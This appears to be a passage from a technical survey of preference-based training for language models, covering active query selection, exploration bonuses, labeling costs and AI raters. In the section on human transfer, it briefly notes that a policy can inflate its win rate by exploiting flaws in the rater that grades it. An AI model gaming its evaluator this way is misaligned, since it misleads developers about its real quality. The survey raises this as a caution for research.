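The models make the same prediction on pairs 1 and 3, so people's answers there can't distinguish between them. Two of the models must be badly wrong on pair 2, and the answer will be evidence of which two.

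Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose pairs by the information gain in the last column. For $M$ reward models with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and an average prediction of $\bar{p}$, it is

$$I=H(\bar{p})-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a two-way choice is and peaks at 1 bit when $p$ is 50%. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain even if the developers knew which reward model was right.

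Many teams use the variance of the predictions instead of the information gain because variance is simpler. The two measures usually favor similar pairs, but they can differ. A pair with predictions of 40% and 60% has the same variance as a pair with predictions of 1% and 21%, but the information gain is three times as high for the second pair because its answer contains less noise.

In pessimistic training, disagreement between reward models is a reason to avoid a response, but here it is a reason to ask people to judge it. Both uses fail when all the models make the same mistake, because the models then agree and the selection rule skips the pairs that would reveal the mistake.

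How informative a judgment is also depends on who makes it. A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes methods that choose the rater as well as the pair of responses, because raters differ in expertise and reliability.

### Early attempts

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues started with ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and chose those on which their three reward models' predictions varied most. They then repeated the training with random pairs, using a program instead of people to judge them. On some tasks, the chosen pairs gave worse results than the random ones.

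Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation. Three predictions give only a rough estimate of variance, so some pairs probably ranked high by chance. Judging a high-variance pair also may not improve the policy, since the models' predictions may differ on behavior that a good policy would never produce. Shin and colleagues had more success with stored robot trajectories, where pairs chosen for disagreement worked better than random pairs on four of five tasks.

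Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, applied the idea to language models. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws one plausible reward model at random and takes the response it scores highest, then draws another reward model to choose the second response in the same way. The rater therefore compares two responses that could each be the best. This method needed far fewer judgments to perform well, but the results depended heavily on how the team estimated uncertainty and which selection rule it used. The team used the judgments to update only the reward model, not the language model.

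### The 2026 DeepMind experiment

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026, Asghari and colleagues let the policy learn too. The starting model was a version of Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters. The simulated rater was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team had 200,000 training prompts, each used for one comparison, and added a fourth procedure, with chosen queries, to the three schedules described earlier:

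| Procedure | Source of the judged responses | When the models learn | Which pair the rater judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Starting model | After all the judgments are in | Random |
| Periodic retraining | Most recently retrained policy | After every 25,600 judgments, restarting both models each time | Random |
| Continuous updating | Current policy | After every 64 judgments | Random |
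| Continuous updating with chosen queries | Current policy | After every 64 judgments | The pair with the most disagreement |

The last procedure needs many reward models, and 100 separate ones of this size would require a lot of computation. The team instead gave one reward model 100 extra *heads*, which are small networks that turn its internal representation of a response into a score. Each head combines a network with fixed random weights and a network whose weights are trained. Training makes the heads' scores more similar on responses like those the rater has judged, while the fixed random networks keep the scores different on unfamiliar responses. In total, the additions increased the number of parameters by well under 5%.

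One step of training works as follows:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts. It samples each token from the five most probable ones, which keeps the responses varied.
2. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For every pair, each of the 100 heads predicts the chance that the rater prefers the first response, and the algorithm selects the pair with the highest variance.
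3. The simulated rater chooses a winner in each of the 64 selected pairs.
4. The main reward model learns from these choices. The 100 heads then learn from the same choices individually, without changing the part of the network they share.
5. The policy learns from the judged pair for each prompt, and from the pair with the highest and lowest scores among the sixteen responses. It then writes sixteen responses to each of 64 further prompts and learns from the two highest- and two lowest-scoring ones, with no new judgments.

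Setting aside the penalty for moving away from the running average of the policy's parameters, the policy update for a response $y$ paired with $y'$ is

$$\Delta\theta=\left(\hat{p}(y\succ y')-\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the main reward model's prediction. The algorithm uses every pair in both orders. If the prediction is 73% and $\epsilon$ is zero, the preferred response gets a signal of +0.23 and the other gets −0.23.

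The constant $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*. Without it, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed, as earlier online algorithms had. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the two signals would be +0.28 and −0.18, so the preferred response would gain more than the other lost. A plausible reason this helps is that probability taken from a response can end up on worse ones, as in DPO. Keeping an earlier copy of the policy or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but both led to lower win rates.

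Continuous updating without a reward model did somewhat better than the fixed-data procedure, which used a reward model, but was not competitive with continuous updating that used one.

### What produced the tenfold gain

The team measured each policy's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, using the simulated rater's preference probabilities. With chosen queries, fewer than 20,000 judgments produced the same win rate as 200,000 judgments with fixed data.

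In the win-rate plots, periodic retraining and plain continuous updating do better than fixed data, and chosen queries add a further large improvement. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, also notes that the two intermediate procedures help but fall short of continuous updating with chosen queries. The tenfold figure therefore reflects the combined effect of continuous updating and chosen queries.

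The evidence for chosen queries is the cleaner of the two because the continuous procedures differ in little besides how they pick pairs. The procedure with chosen queries also has a more elaborate main head, but the team found that this head did not improve the other procedures.

Continuous updating uses newer judgments than the fixed-data procedure does. It also adds the nudge and trains the policy on the best and worst of sixteen responses, whereas the fixed-data policy learns from a random pair. A frozen reward model could also rank sixteen responses, so some of the gain may come from using the reward model better. On the other hand, the team tuned each procedure separately and, for the fixed-data procedure, kept whichever saved policy had the highest win rate on a set of test prompts.

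Periodic retraining does not benefit from new responses until the first 25,600 judgments have been collected. Until then, the rater has judged only the starting model's responses, as with fixed data. The comparison at 20,000 judgments is therefore weak evidence about whether shorter rounds of a few thousand judgments each would be enough.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million judgments with their method would match a billion with fixed data. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each procedure's win rate $w$ after $n$ judgments:

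$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The win rate is 50% at $n=a$ and rises faster after that when $b$ is larger. If $b$ is 0.1, ten times as many judgments would cut the remaining losses by about 21%.

The projection depends heavily on the values of $b$, as setting the two curves equal shows. Between 20,000 and a million judgments, the new method's data grows 50-fold. For the gain to rise from 10 to 1,000 over that range, the equivalent amount of fixed data has to grow 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. The new method's $b$ must therefore be about 2.2 times the $b$ for fixed data ($\log 5{,}000/\log 50$). If it were 1.8 times, the gain at a million judgments would be about 230 instead of 1,000.

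The experiment measured the tenfold gain, but the thousandfold gain is a guess about data that nobody has collected. A million judgments is five times as many as the experiment used, and a billion is 5,000 times as many. The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100%, which is unlikely. On a prompt with a one-word answer, two good policies will often write the same thing, so the rater will prefer each one half the time. If this happened on a tenth of the prompts, the win rate could never exceed 95%.

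### Whether the gain would carry over to people

The same simulated rater supplied the judgments and graded the finished policies, so a policy could raise its win rate by learning to exploit a flaw in that rater. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the choices of a weak reward model and used the same model to grade them. Win rates often passed 90%, while accuracy on standard benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10 points. The DeepMind rater was much stronger, which makes such a collapse less likely, but independent human judges would have been a better test.

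The simulated rater also followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner's reward model assumes, whereas real raters are less consistent. With people, some of the disagreement between heads could come from inconsistent labels instead of gaps in the data, and the algorithm might use many of its questions on pairs where no answer would resolve the disagreement.

Speed is another obstacle, since the algorithm waits for 64 judgments before each update. Labels in Ziegler and colleagues' project typically took about 30 minutes to come back. At that rate, 20,000 judgments would take six and a half days and a million would take nearly eleven months. Larger batches would be faster, but the algorithm has to choose every question in a batch before any answers arrive.

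The algorithm takes prompts in random order and selects one pair of responses to compare for each. If all sixteen responses to a prompt say the same thing, comparing even the best pair provides little useful information. As a next step, Asghari and colleagues suggest selecting prompts too, which could increase the gain.

### Other tests from 2026

Choosing which pairs to label has worked less well with real human labels. Most of Zhou and Biyik's experiments used simulated control tasks, in which a reward model learned from comparisons of stored trajectories. Their method tracks uncertainty along a small number of directions in the reward network's parameter space, so it can generate many plausible reward models without training each one. It needed no more comparisons than four other ways of estimating uncertainty and ran much faster. But in a test with crowdworkers' labels, none of the methods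 did better with chosen pairs than with random ones.

Oh and colleagues also found little or no benefit from selecting pairs for language models, using reward models and GPT-5 models as raters. They trained four policies of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and compared random selection with a two-stage rule. The rule first kept the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implied reward. Win rates were no better than with random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

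The rule did help in one unstable setting. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to avoid harmful responses, choosing pairs at random lowered its benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average with one rater and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With pairs chosen by the rule, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

This is a warning about active learning in general, but it tests the DeepMind algorithm only indirectly. Oh and colleagues did not use a separate reward model or measure disagreement between several reward models. A large difference in implied reward can even mean the policy is already confident about which response is better.

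Pairs of responses with large differences in quality can still make good training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for selecting among responses from 30 language models, using another language model as the judge. The policy being trained did not write the responses, so this method is suited to building a dataset rather than correcting the policy's current mistakes.

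Suppose the reward model estimates that the first response in pair A scores 3 higher than the second, give or take 1, and that the responses in pair B score the same, give or take 2. The predicted chance that the first response wins is then between 88% and 98% for pair A, and between 12% and 88% for pair B. A rule that chooses the pair with the greatest uncertainty would choose B. One of the two new rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose would choose A, because its highest plausible chance of a win is 98%, compared with 88% for B.

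Their two new rules produced better policies and reward models than the older ones, including the rule that picks the most uncertain pair. They matched the results of earlier ways of building datasets with as little as a sixth of the data. The better policies make sense for DPO, since a policy can learn from the difference within a pair even when the winner is predictable. The better reward models are more surprising, because a predictable answer should add little information. One possible reason is that the judge makes fewer mistakes on clear-cut pairs.

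The variety of the responses may explain why Melikidze and colleagues found a benefit and Oh and colleagues did not. Thirty models of different sizes produce both very good and very bad responses. A single policy's responses are much more alike, so a random pair may be nearly as useful as a chosen one. This does not explain the DeepMind result, where choosing among sixteen responses from one policy helped a lot. The better uncertainty estimates or larger number of judgments may explain that benefit.

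### Exploration bonuses

Only responses that the policy produces can be selected for judgment. In the earlier example with replies A, B and C, a good reply with one mistaken low rating became so rare that new judgments would probably miss it. An *exploration bonus* addresses this by adding to the reward of responses whose quality is uncertain, so the policy produces them more often. This optimism is the opposite of the pessimism that suits fixed data. It is suitable when new judgments are coming because a response that turns out to be bad soon loses its bonus.

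Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so an optimistic method has to specify a baseline that a response might beat. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that a poor choice of baseline can make exploration fail.

Suppose there are three possible responses. The first has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and the policy starts by giving each a third of the time. An earlier method measures optimism relative to a fixed response, which here is the first. There is a 44% chance that the first comparison involves only the other two. Nothing is then known about how they compare with the first response, so the method optimistically assumes that at least one of them is much better. The next policy almost never gives the first response, so the following comparisons are again between the other two and don't resolve the uncertainty.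 If the largest reward that the method considers possible is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first response appears less than once in 22,000 samples. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy remains far from the best one for about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing every new response with one from the starting model can fail too. If the starting model is poor, almost any new response wins. For example, two responses with rewards 10 and 8 higher than the starting model's would win 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If the two were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

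Li and Yan's solution is to measure optimism relative to the current policy, $\pi_t$. In each round, the reward model is

$$r_{t+1}=\arg\max_r\left[\ell(r,D_t)+\alpha_t\,J^*(r;\pi_t)\right]$$

$\ell$ measures how well a reward function $r$ fits the comparisons so far, $D_t$. $J^*$ is the highest value of the KL-penalized objective that any policy could reach under $r$, minus the current policy's average reward. The constant $\alpha_t$ sets the strength of the optimism. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, the formula selects one under which a large improvement is possible. The next policy is the best one for that reward function, and the rater compares one of its responses with one from the previous policy to test whether the predicted improvement is real.

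Their theorem limits the *regret*, which is the policy's total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds. With high probability, it is at most proportional to

$$\left(\tau+\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}\right)\times\text{a polynomial in }A,\ r_{\max}\text{ and }\log T$$

where $A$ is the number of possible responses and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The constants $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are larger when the starting model rarely gives responses that people strongly prefer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent of $T$ is 0.52, so ten times as many rounds reduce the limit on the average shortfall about threefold, ignoring logarithms. Earlier guarantees had an exponent of 0.5 but included a factor that grows exponentially with $r_{\max}/\beta$. When that ratio is 10, the factor is about 22,000.

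The theorem covers only a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and it assumes that judgments follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The limit grows with $A$, which is enormous for ordinary text, so it isn't useful for a language model. The advice about which responses to compare still applies.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a bonus for language models called DEPO. They describe each response by 512 numbers taken from the starting model's internal state. For two responses whose descriptions differ by $\psi$, the bonus is

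$$b=\gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}$$

where $\gamma$ sets its size and $V$ summarizes the differences in all past comparisons. The bonus is large if the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not. Under a typical setting, it falls to a tenth of its initial size after 99 comparisons that differ in exactly the same way. The accompanying theorem limits the regret to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, but assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the practical version of DEPO replaces the theorem's value of $\gamma$ with an estimate.

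In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a reward model served as the rater for three rounds. DEPO's final win rate on general prompts was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for online DPO without a bonus and 92.4% for the best earlier bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a different judge, DEPO scored 41.6, online DPO without a bonus scored 36.1, and the best earlier bonus scored 40.1. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs, using test cases instead of a rater to decide which of two programs was better. The model trained with DEPO solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5% for DPO without a bonus and 15.2% for the best earlier bonus.

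## What each setting costs, and how old and new judgments are combined

Learning from fewer judgments saves money on human labor, but collecting them while the policy trains adds costs elsewhere.

| Cost | Fixed dataset | Iterative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Human labor | Often more judgments for the same quality, but only one purchase | Often fewer judgments for the same quality, but new ones for each new policy |
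| Computing | One round of training | New responses for people to judge, and more training after each round |
| Engineering | Separate steps that a team can test one at a time | Labeling and training software that has to work together |
| Waiting | Raters can all work at once, before training | Each round has to wait for the one before it |

Training directly on stored pairs needs the least computation. In the experiment comparing DPO with DP3O, ordinary DPO took about a third as long as iterative DPO.

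If a team retrains from scratch after each round, shorter rounds increase the total training compute. Suppose the team collects its judgments in $k$ equal rounds and, after each one, trains new models on everything collected so far. If training compute is proportional to the number of judgments, the total is $(k+1)/2$ times the compute needed to train once at the end, or 4.5 times for 8 rounds and 8.5 times for 16.

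Asghari and colleagues avoid this by updating their existing models after every batch. Their method generates 32 responses for each judgment, compared with four in their fixed-data procedure, but it needs far fewer judgments. At 20,000 judgments it generates 640,000 responses, while the fixed-data procedure generates 800,000 for 200,000 judgments, so iteration doesn't have to require more computing.

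### What a judgment costs

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Training took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little, because computing already cost nearly as much as labor.

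Those comparisons cost less than a cent each because people were watching clips of one or two seconds. Text takes longer to judge. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) paid crowdworkers $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings. That is about 17 cents per judgment, or 33 seconds of work if all the money went on wages.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent figure of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. Each comparison took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 trained people produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. Some were co-authors who worked without extra pay, so a company that hired everyone might pay more.

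A dataset entry also costs more than a single judgment. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five people judged each sample, and at least two people reviewed every judgment. An entry with five judgments and two reviews of each takes 15 pieces of human work.

*HelpSteer* (2023) points out that the work of rating grows in proportion to the number of responses per prompt, while the work of comparing grows with the square of that number. Four responses need 4 ratings or 6 comparisons, and sixteen need 16 ratings or 120 comparisons. A team can reduce the difference by comparing only some of the pairs.

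Public prices for expert judgments are scarce, but the cost can be roughly estimated from the time involved. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Across their dataset, a conversation and its two responses averaged about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. At an assumed $60 an hour, each judgment costs $4, so a comparison with three to five raters costs $12 to $20 before any reviews.

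Companies usually buy judgments in bulk. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the data from those weeks. Buyers have to reserve raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

This schedule is a particular problem for iterative feedback because, if the new policy is late, raters may have to spend their reserved weeks judging responses from a version the team has little confidence in.

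### When iteration pays for itself

Suppose a judgment costs $1, and a policy needs 200,000 fixed judgments or 20,000 iterative ones to reach the same quality. Iteration then saves $180,000 on labor, so it pays if its extra computing, engineering and delay cost less than that. In general, the limit is

$$C_{\text{extra}}<p\,(N_{\text{fixed}}-N_{\text{iterative}})$$

where $p$ is the price of a judgment and the two $N$s are the numbers the developer still has to buy.

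| Situation | Fixed judgments to buy | Iterative judgments to buy | Saving on labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold saving | 200,000 | 20,000 | $180,000 |
| Twofold saving | 200,000 | 100,000 | $100,000 |
| Tenfold saving, but 150,000 suitable judgments exist | 50,000 | 20,000 | $30,000 |
| Tenfold saving, but all 200,000 exist | 0 | 20,000 | −$20,000 |

In the last case, iteration costs $20,000 more in labor alone, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the policy enough to justify the expense. Old judgments would often reduce the number of new ones needed, but the third and fourth rows don't include that reduction.

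The tenfold figure comes from the DeepMind experiment, which used a simulated rater. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on choosing queries at two to five times. A fivefold reduction would still save $160,000, and a thousandfold reduction would save only $199,800. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few multiples, and the price of a judgment matters more than whether the reduction is fivefold or tenfold. At $0.10 per judgment, a tenfold reduction saves $18,000, which would not pay for much engineering. At $15 for an expert comparison, it saves $2.7 million.

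Delay can quickly use up the savings. If each week of delay costs a company $25,000 and iteration adds four weeks, $80,000 of the original $180,000 saving is left for computing and engineering. The same delay would use up all of a twofold saving. But a small team of raters may take longer to produce a large fixed dataset than to complete several rounds. At 2,500 comparisons a week, the rate in Liu and colleagues' project, 20,000 comparisons would take eight weeks and 200,000 would take 80.

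Engineering costs are easier to justify when a company can use the same software again. Software that costs $300,000 would not pay for itself on one project if it saves $180,000 per project, but it could over three.

All of this assumes that both settings can reach the same quality. If the early responses never show the behavior that people need to judge, as in the game of Pong with endless rallies, more fixed judgments won't help, no matter how much is spent on them.

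### What else a fixed dataset is good for

A developer can train twenty policies with different settings on the same stored judgments without paying for any more. With live collection, each new run needs new judgments, because a slightly different policy produces different responses. Fixed data therefore makes it much easier to tell whether a change to the method helped.

Other teams can also reuse the data. Rafailov et al. and Tang et al. both ran experiments with OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons, and neither team had to hire labelers to train its policies. Nvidia released HelpSteer3-Preference under a license that allows commercial use. Most companies are less open, and according to the textbook, the default terms of labeling contracts often prohibit buyers from publishing the data.

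Researchers can also check stored judgments and correct them years later. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public comparisons, nearly all involving text written by AI models. They removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with their test prompts. A language model flagged about 28,000 pairs that might contain personal information, most of which were harmless. People and AI raters then checked a small part of the collection, and automatic filters sorted the rest.

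The team kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. When it reversed the labels on some of the discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average score of its best reward model across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels had evidently been wrong. In a live system, such labels could have affected the policy before anyone noticed.

### How stored judgments age

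A dataset becomes less useful as models improve, even if every judgment in it was correct. If people compared poor summaries with mediocre ones in 2022, their choices are little help in deciding which of two good summaries from a current policy is better.

Wang and colleagues describe this problem in two early public datasets, Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAssistant. The responses came from a few models that were weak by 2025 standards, and the prompts were simple because there was little point in asking those models difficult questions. Their own dataset has conversations more than three times as long as its predecessor's, but its responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so it will also become outdated as models improve.

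The textbook recommends collecting judgments on responses from the current family of models. This is less strict than using only the latest policy, and it fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a slight mismatch between policy and data did no harm.

Age is only one of several things that determine a dataset's value. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets or mixtures, using the same method, and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks:

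| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | 68.2 |
| UltraFeedback (2023), labeled by GPT-4 | 68.8 |
| All the datasets together | 68.9 |
| Best single mixture | 69.4 |

HelpSteer3 did better than its predecessor, but it is over four times as large and covers more kinds of tasks. UltraFeedback did slightly better than both despite being older. Combining all the datasets did no better than using one good mixture, so a developer with many old datasets still has to select from them.

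Prompts stay useful longer than judgments, so a team can keep a good collection of prompts, generate new responses with the current policy, and pay people only to judge the new responses. Liu and colleagues tried generating new responses to their prompts, but their budget was too small to do it for millions of pairs.

### Starting with stored judgments and buying new ones

The usual way to combine the two settings is to use stored judgments for the first round of a batched loop and pay people only for the later rounds. The old judgments are enough to train out the obvious mistakes, so people don't spend their time rejecting nonsense.

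Pooling old and new comparisons can leave the new ones with little influence. If a team adds 5,000 new comparisons to 200,000 old ones, the new ones make up 2.4% of the data. Counting each new comparison four times raises that to 9%. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used this kind of weighting in *RLTHF* to combine human judgments with a much larger number of AI labels. Repeating each human judgment four times worked better overall than using it once or eight times. The best number will depend on the data, but they recommend starting high and reducing it as human judgments accumulate.

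They also found that collecting the human judgments over several rounds gave up to 4.2 points more accuracy than collecting them all at once, but splitting them into smaller batches made no clear difference. Since every round takes computing and human time, they recommend about two rounds. Their rounds improved only the labels on existing responses, so a policy that generates new responses may need more rounds.

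### Using stored comparisons to guide live ratings

Old and new feedback may also come in different forms. A developer might have comparisons from the general public and want to adapt a model to one user, who gives each response a score. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a method designed for this case.

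The method keeps track of which reward functions are still plausible. In each round, it draws one of them at random, shows the user the response that scores highest under it, and uses the user's rating to narrow the possibilities. The stored comparisons narrow them before the first live rating. But the old raters may have been careless, or may have wanted something different from what this user wants, so the method has a separate number for each problem. The chance that an old rater preferred A to B is

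$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta(\tilde r_A-\tilde r_B)\big)$$

where $\tilde r$ is the old rater's own reward and $\beta$ is how consistently that rater chose. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If the two rewards differ by 0.1, the rater chooses the better response 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 10 and 62% of the time when it is 5. A second number, $\lambda$, measures how close the old rater's reward is to the user's. The practical version of the method looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the user's reward and $\vartheta$ of the old rater's that minimize

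$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\big(R_s-r_\theta(y_s)\big)^2-\sum_{n}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(r_\vartheta(y_n^w)-r_\vartheta(y_n^l)\big)\Big)+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\|\theta-\vartheta\|^2$$

plus a term for what the developer believed beforehand. The first sum fits the live ratings $R_s$ and the second fits the stored comparisons. The last term pulls the two rewards together, strongly if $\lambda$ is large. If it is small, the user's ratings can easily overrule the old comparisons. To get a random draw, the method adds noise to each part before minimizing.

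In simulations, five stored comparisons from a mediocre simulated rater reduced the total shortfall from the best response by 25% to 50%. The method still outperformed competing methods when it had the wrong values for $\beta$ and $\lambda$. But these were very small problems, usually with ten possible responses, each fully described by four numbers. Five comparisons can cover much of a set of ten responses but almost none of the possible replies to a real prompt. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends the approach to tasks with several steps.

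### Sending only some cases to people

Another option is to have an AI model judge everything and ask people about the cases it probably got wrong. Xu and colleagues did this in several steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the team fits a reward model to its labels.
2. The team ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. A reward model learns the most common patterns best, so a label that it contradicts even after training on it is suspect.
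3. The team reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people judge the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model learns from the human judgments and from the AI labels that had the most support. The process then repeats.
5. The last reward model labels the whole dataset, and the policy trains on it with DPO.

People judged only 6% of Anthropic's pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the Reddit summary pairs (about 6,500). The table shows how often the resulting policies beat the starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

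| Source of the labels | Anthropic's dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Nobody judged anything new for this experiment, in which a small number of human judgments appeared to do better than a full set. The team simulated the human judgments with labels already stored in the datasets. It first fitted a reward model to all the original labels, then reversed the 20% to 25% that disagreed with the model's predictions, and treated the resulting labels as the truth.

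The corrected labels were used because a policy trained on them did better than one trained on the originals. But making these "human" answers took every human label in the dataset, and a reward model had already smoothed out the inconsistencies in those labels. Another reward model can probably reproduce such answers more easily than real people's choices. The comparison with random pairs is more convincing, because both versions used the same corrected labels and the same number of them.

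*AURA* (2026) takes a similar approach to checking an AI judge. It estimates the chance that a person would agree with each of the judge's choices, based on the cases people have already reviewed, and uses the estimates to correct the choices they haven't reviewed.

### AI raters in place of people

AI raters can also entirely replace people in judging new responses during training, as they did in two projects from 2024. Dong and colleagues used a preference model fitted to public datasets. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues prompted a general language model to choose between two fresh responses from the current policy, and trained the policy directly on its choices. A developer can change the criteria for these choices by editing the prompt.

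Liu and colleagues put the cost of an AI label at a tenth to a hundredth of a human one. Their example budget of $50,000 assumes $0.50 per human label and $0.05 per AI label. They suggest spending half on 50,000 human judgments and the rest on 500,000 AI labels and several million automatic checks at $0.01 each. The human and AI labels alone would use the whole budget, leaving nothing for the automatic checks. At these prices, though, the same money buys ten times as many AI labels as human ones.

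Low prices also make saving labels a much weaker reason to iterate. At $0.05 per label, reducing 200,000 labels to 20,000 saves only $9,000. But an AI rater answers in seconds, which removes most of the waiting that makes iteration expensive. A developer with an AI rater would therefore iterate mainly to get labels on current responses.

Agreement with people is lower than the price might lead one to hope. Liu and colleagues had different raters repeat judgments that trained people had already made:

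| Rater | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-judged examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The people who made the original judgments could use search engines and AI models, and they followed the same guidelines as the AI raters. This favors the last two rows. The gap between the first two rows is more informative, and it is larger on subjective questions, where there is nothing to look up.

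Labels from AI models alone also did little for training. Using them to filter a batch of public comparisons raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Much of the human advantage depended on how people worked. In a separate test, judgments from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while judgments from people with guidelines and tools added 3.2. A company that pays people to compare responses without guidelines or tools may get little more than it would from an AI rater.

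Human and AI labels differ in the kind of errors they contain, as well as the number. A chapter on the publisher Manning's website gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but not the bias. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. A policy trained on GPT-4's choices will therefore pick up some of its style, whether or not people like that style. OpenAI's terms also limit the commercial use of such data.

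Repeating the process does not remove these errors. When Xu and colleagues ran their procedure for five rounds without any human judgments, accuracy on Anthropic's pairs rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human judgments, it reached 87.7%.

Most of these results involve models from 2024 and early 2025. Today's models are much better at checking facts, mathematics and code, so the gap on objective questions has probably narrowed. It is less clear that they are better at predicting which of two stories people will enjoy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that AI preference data performs about as well as human data in academic work, but leading AI companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.
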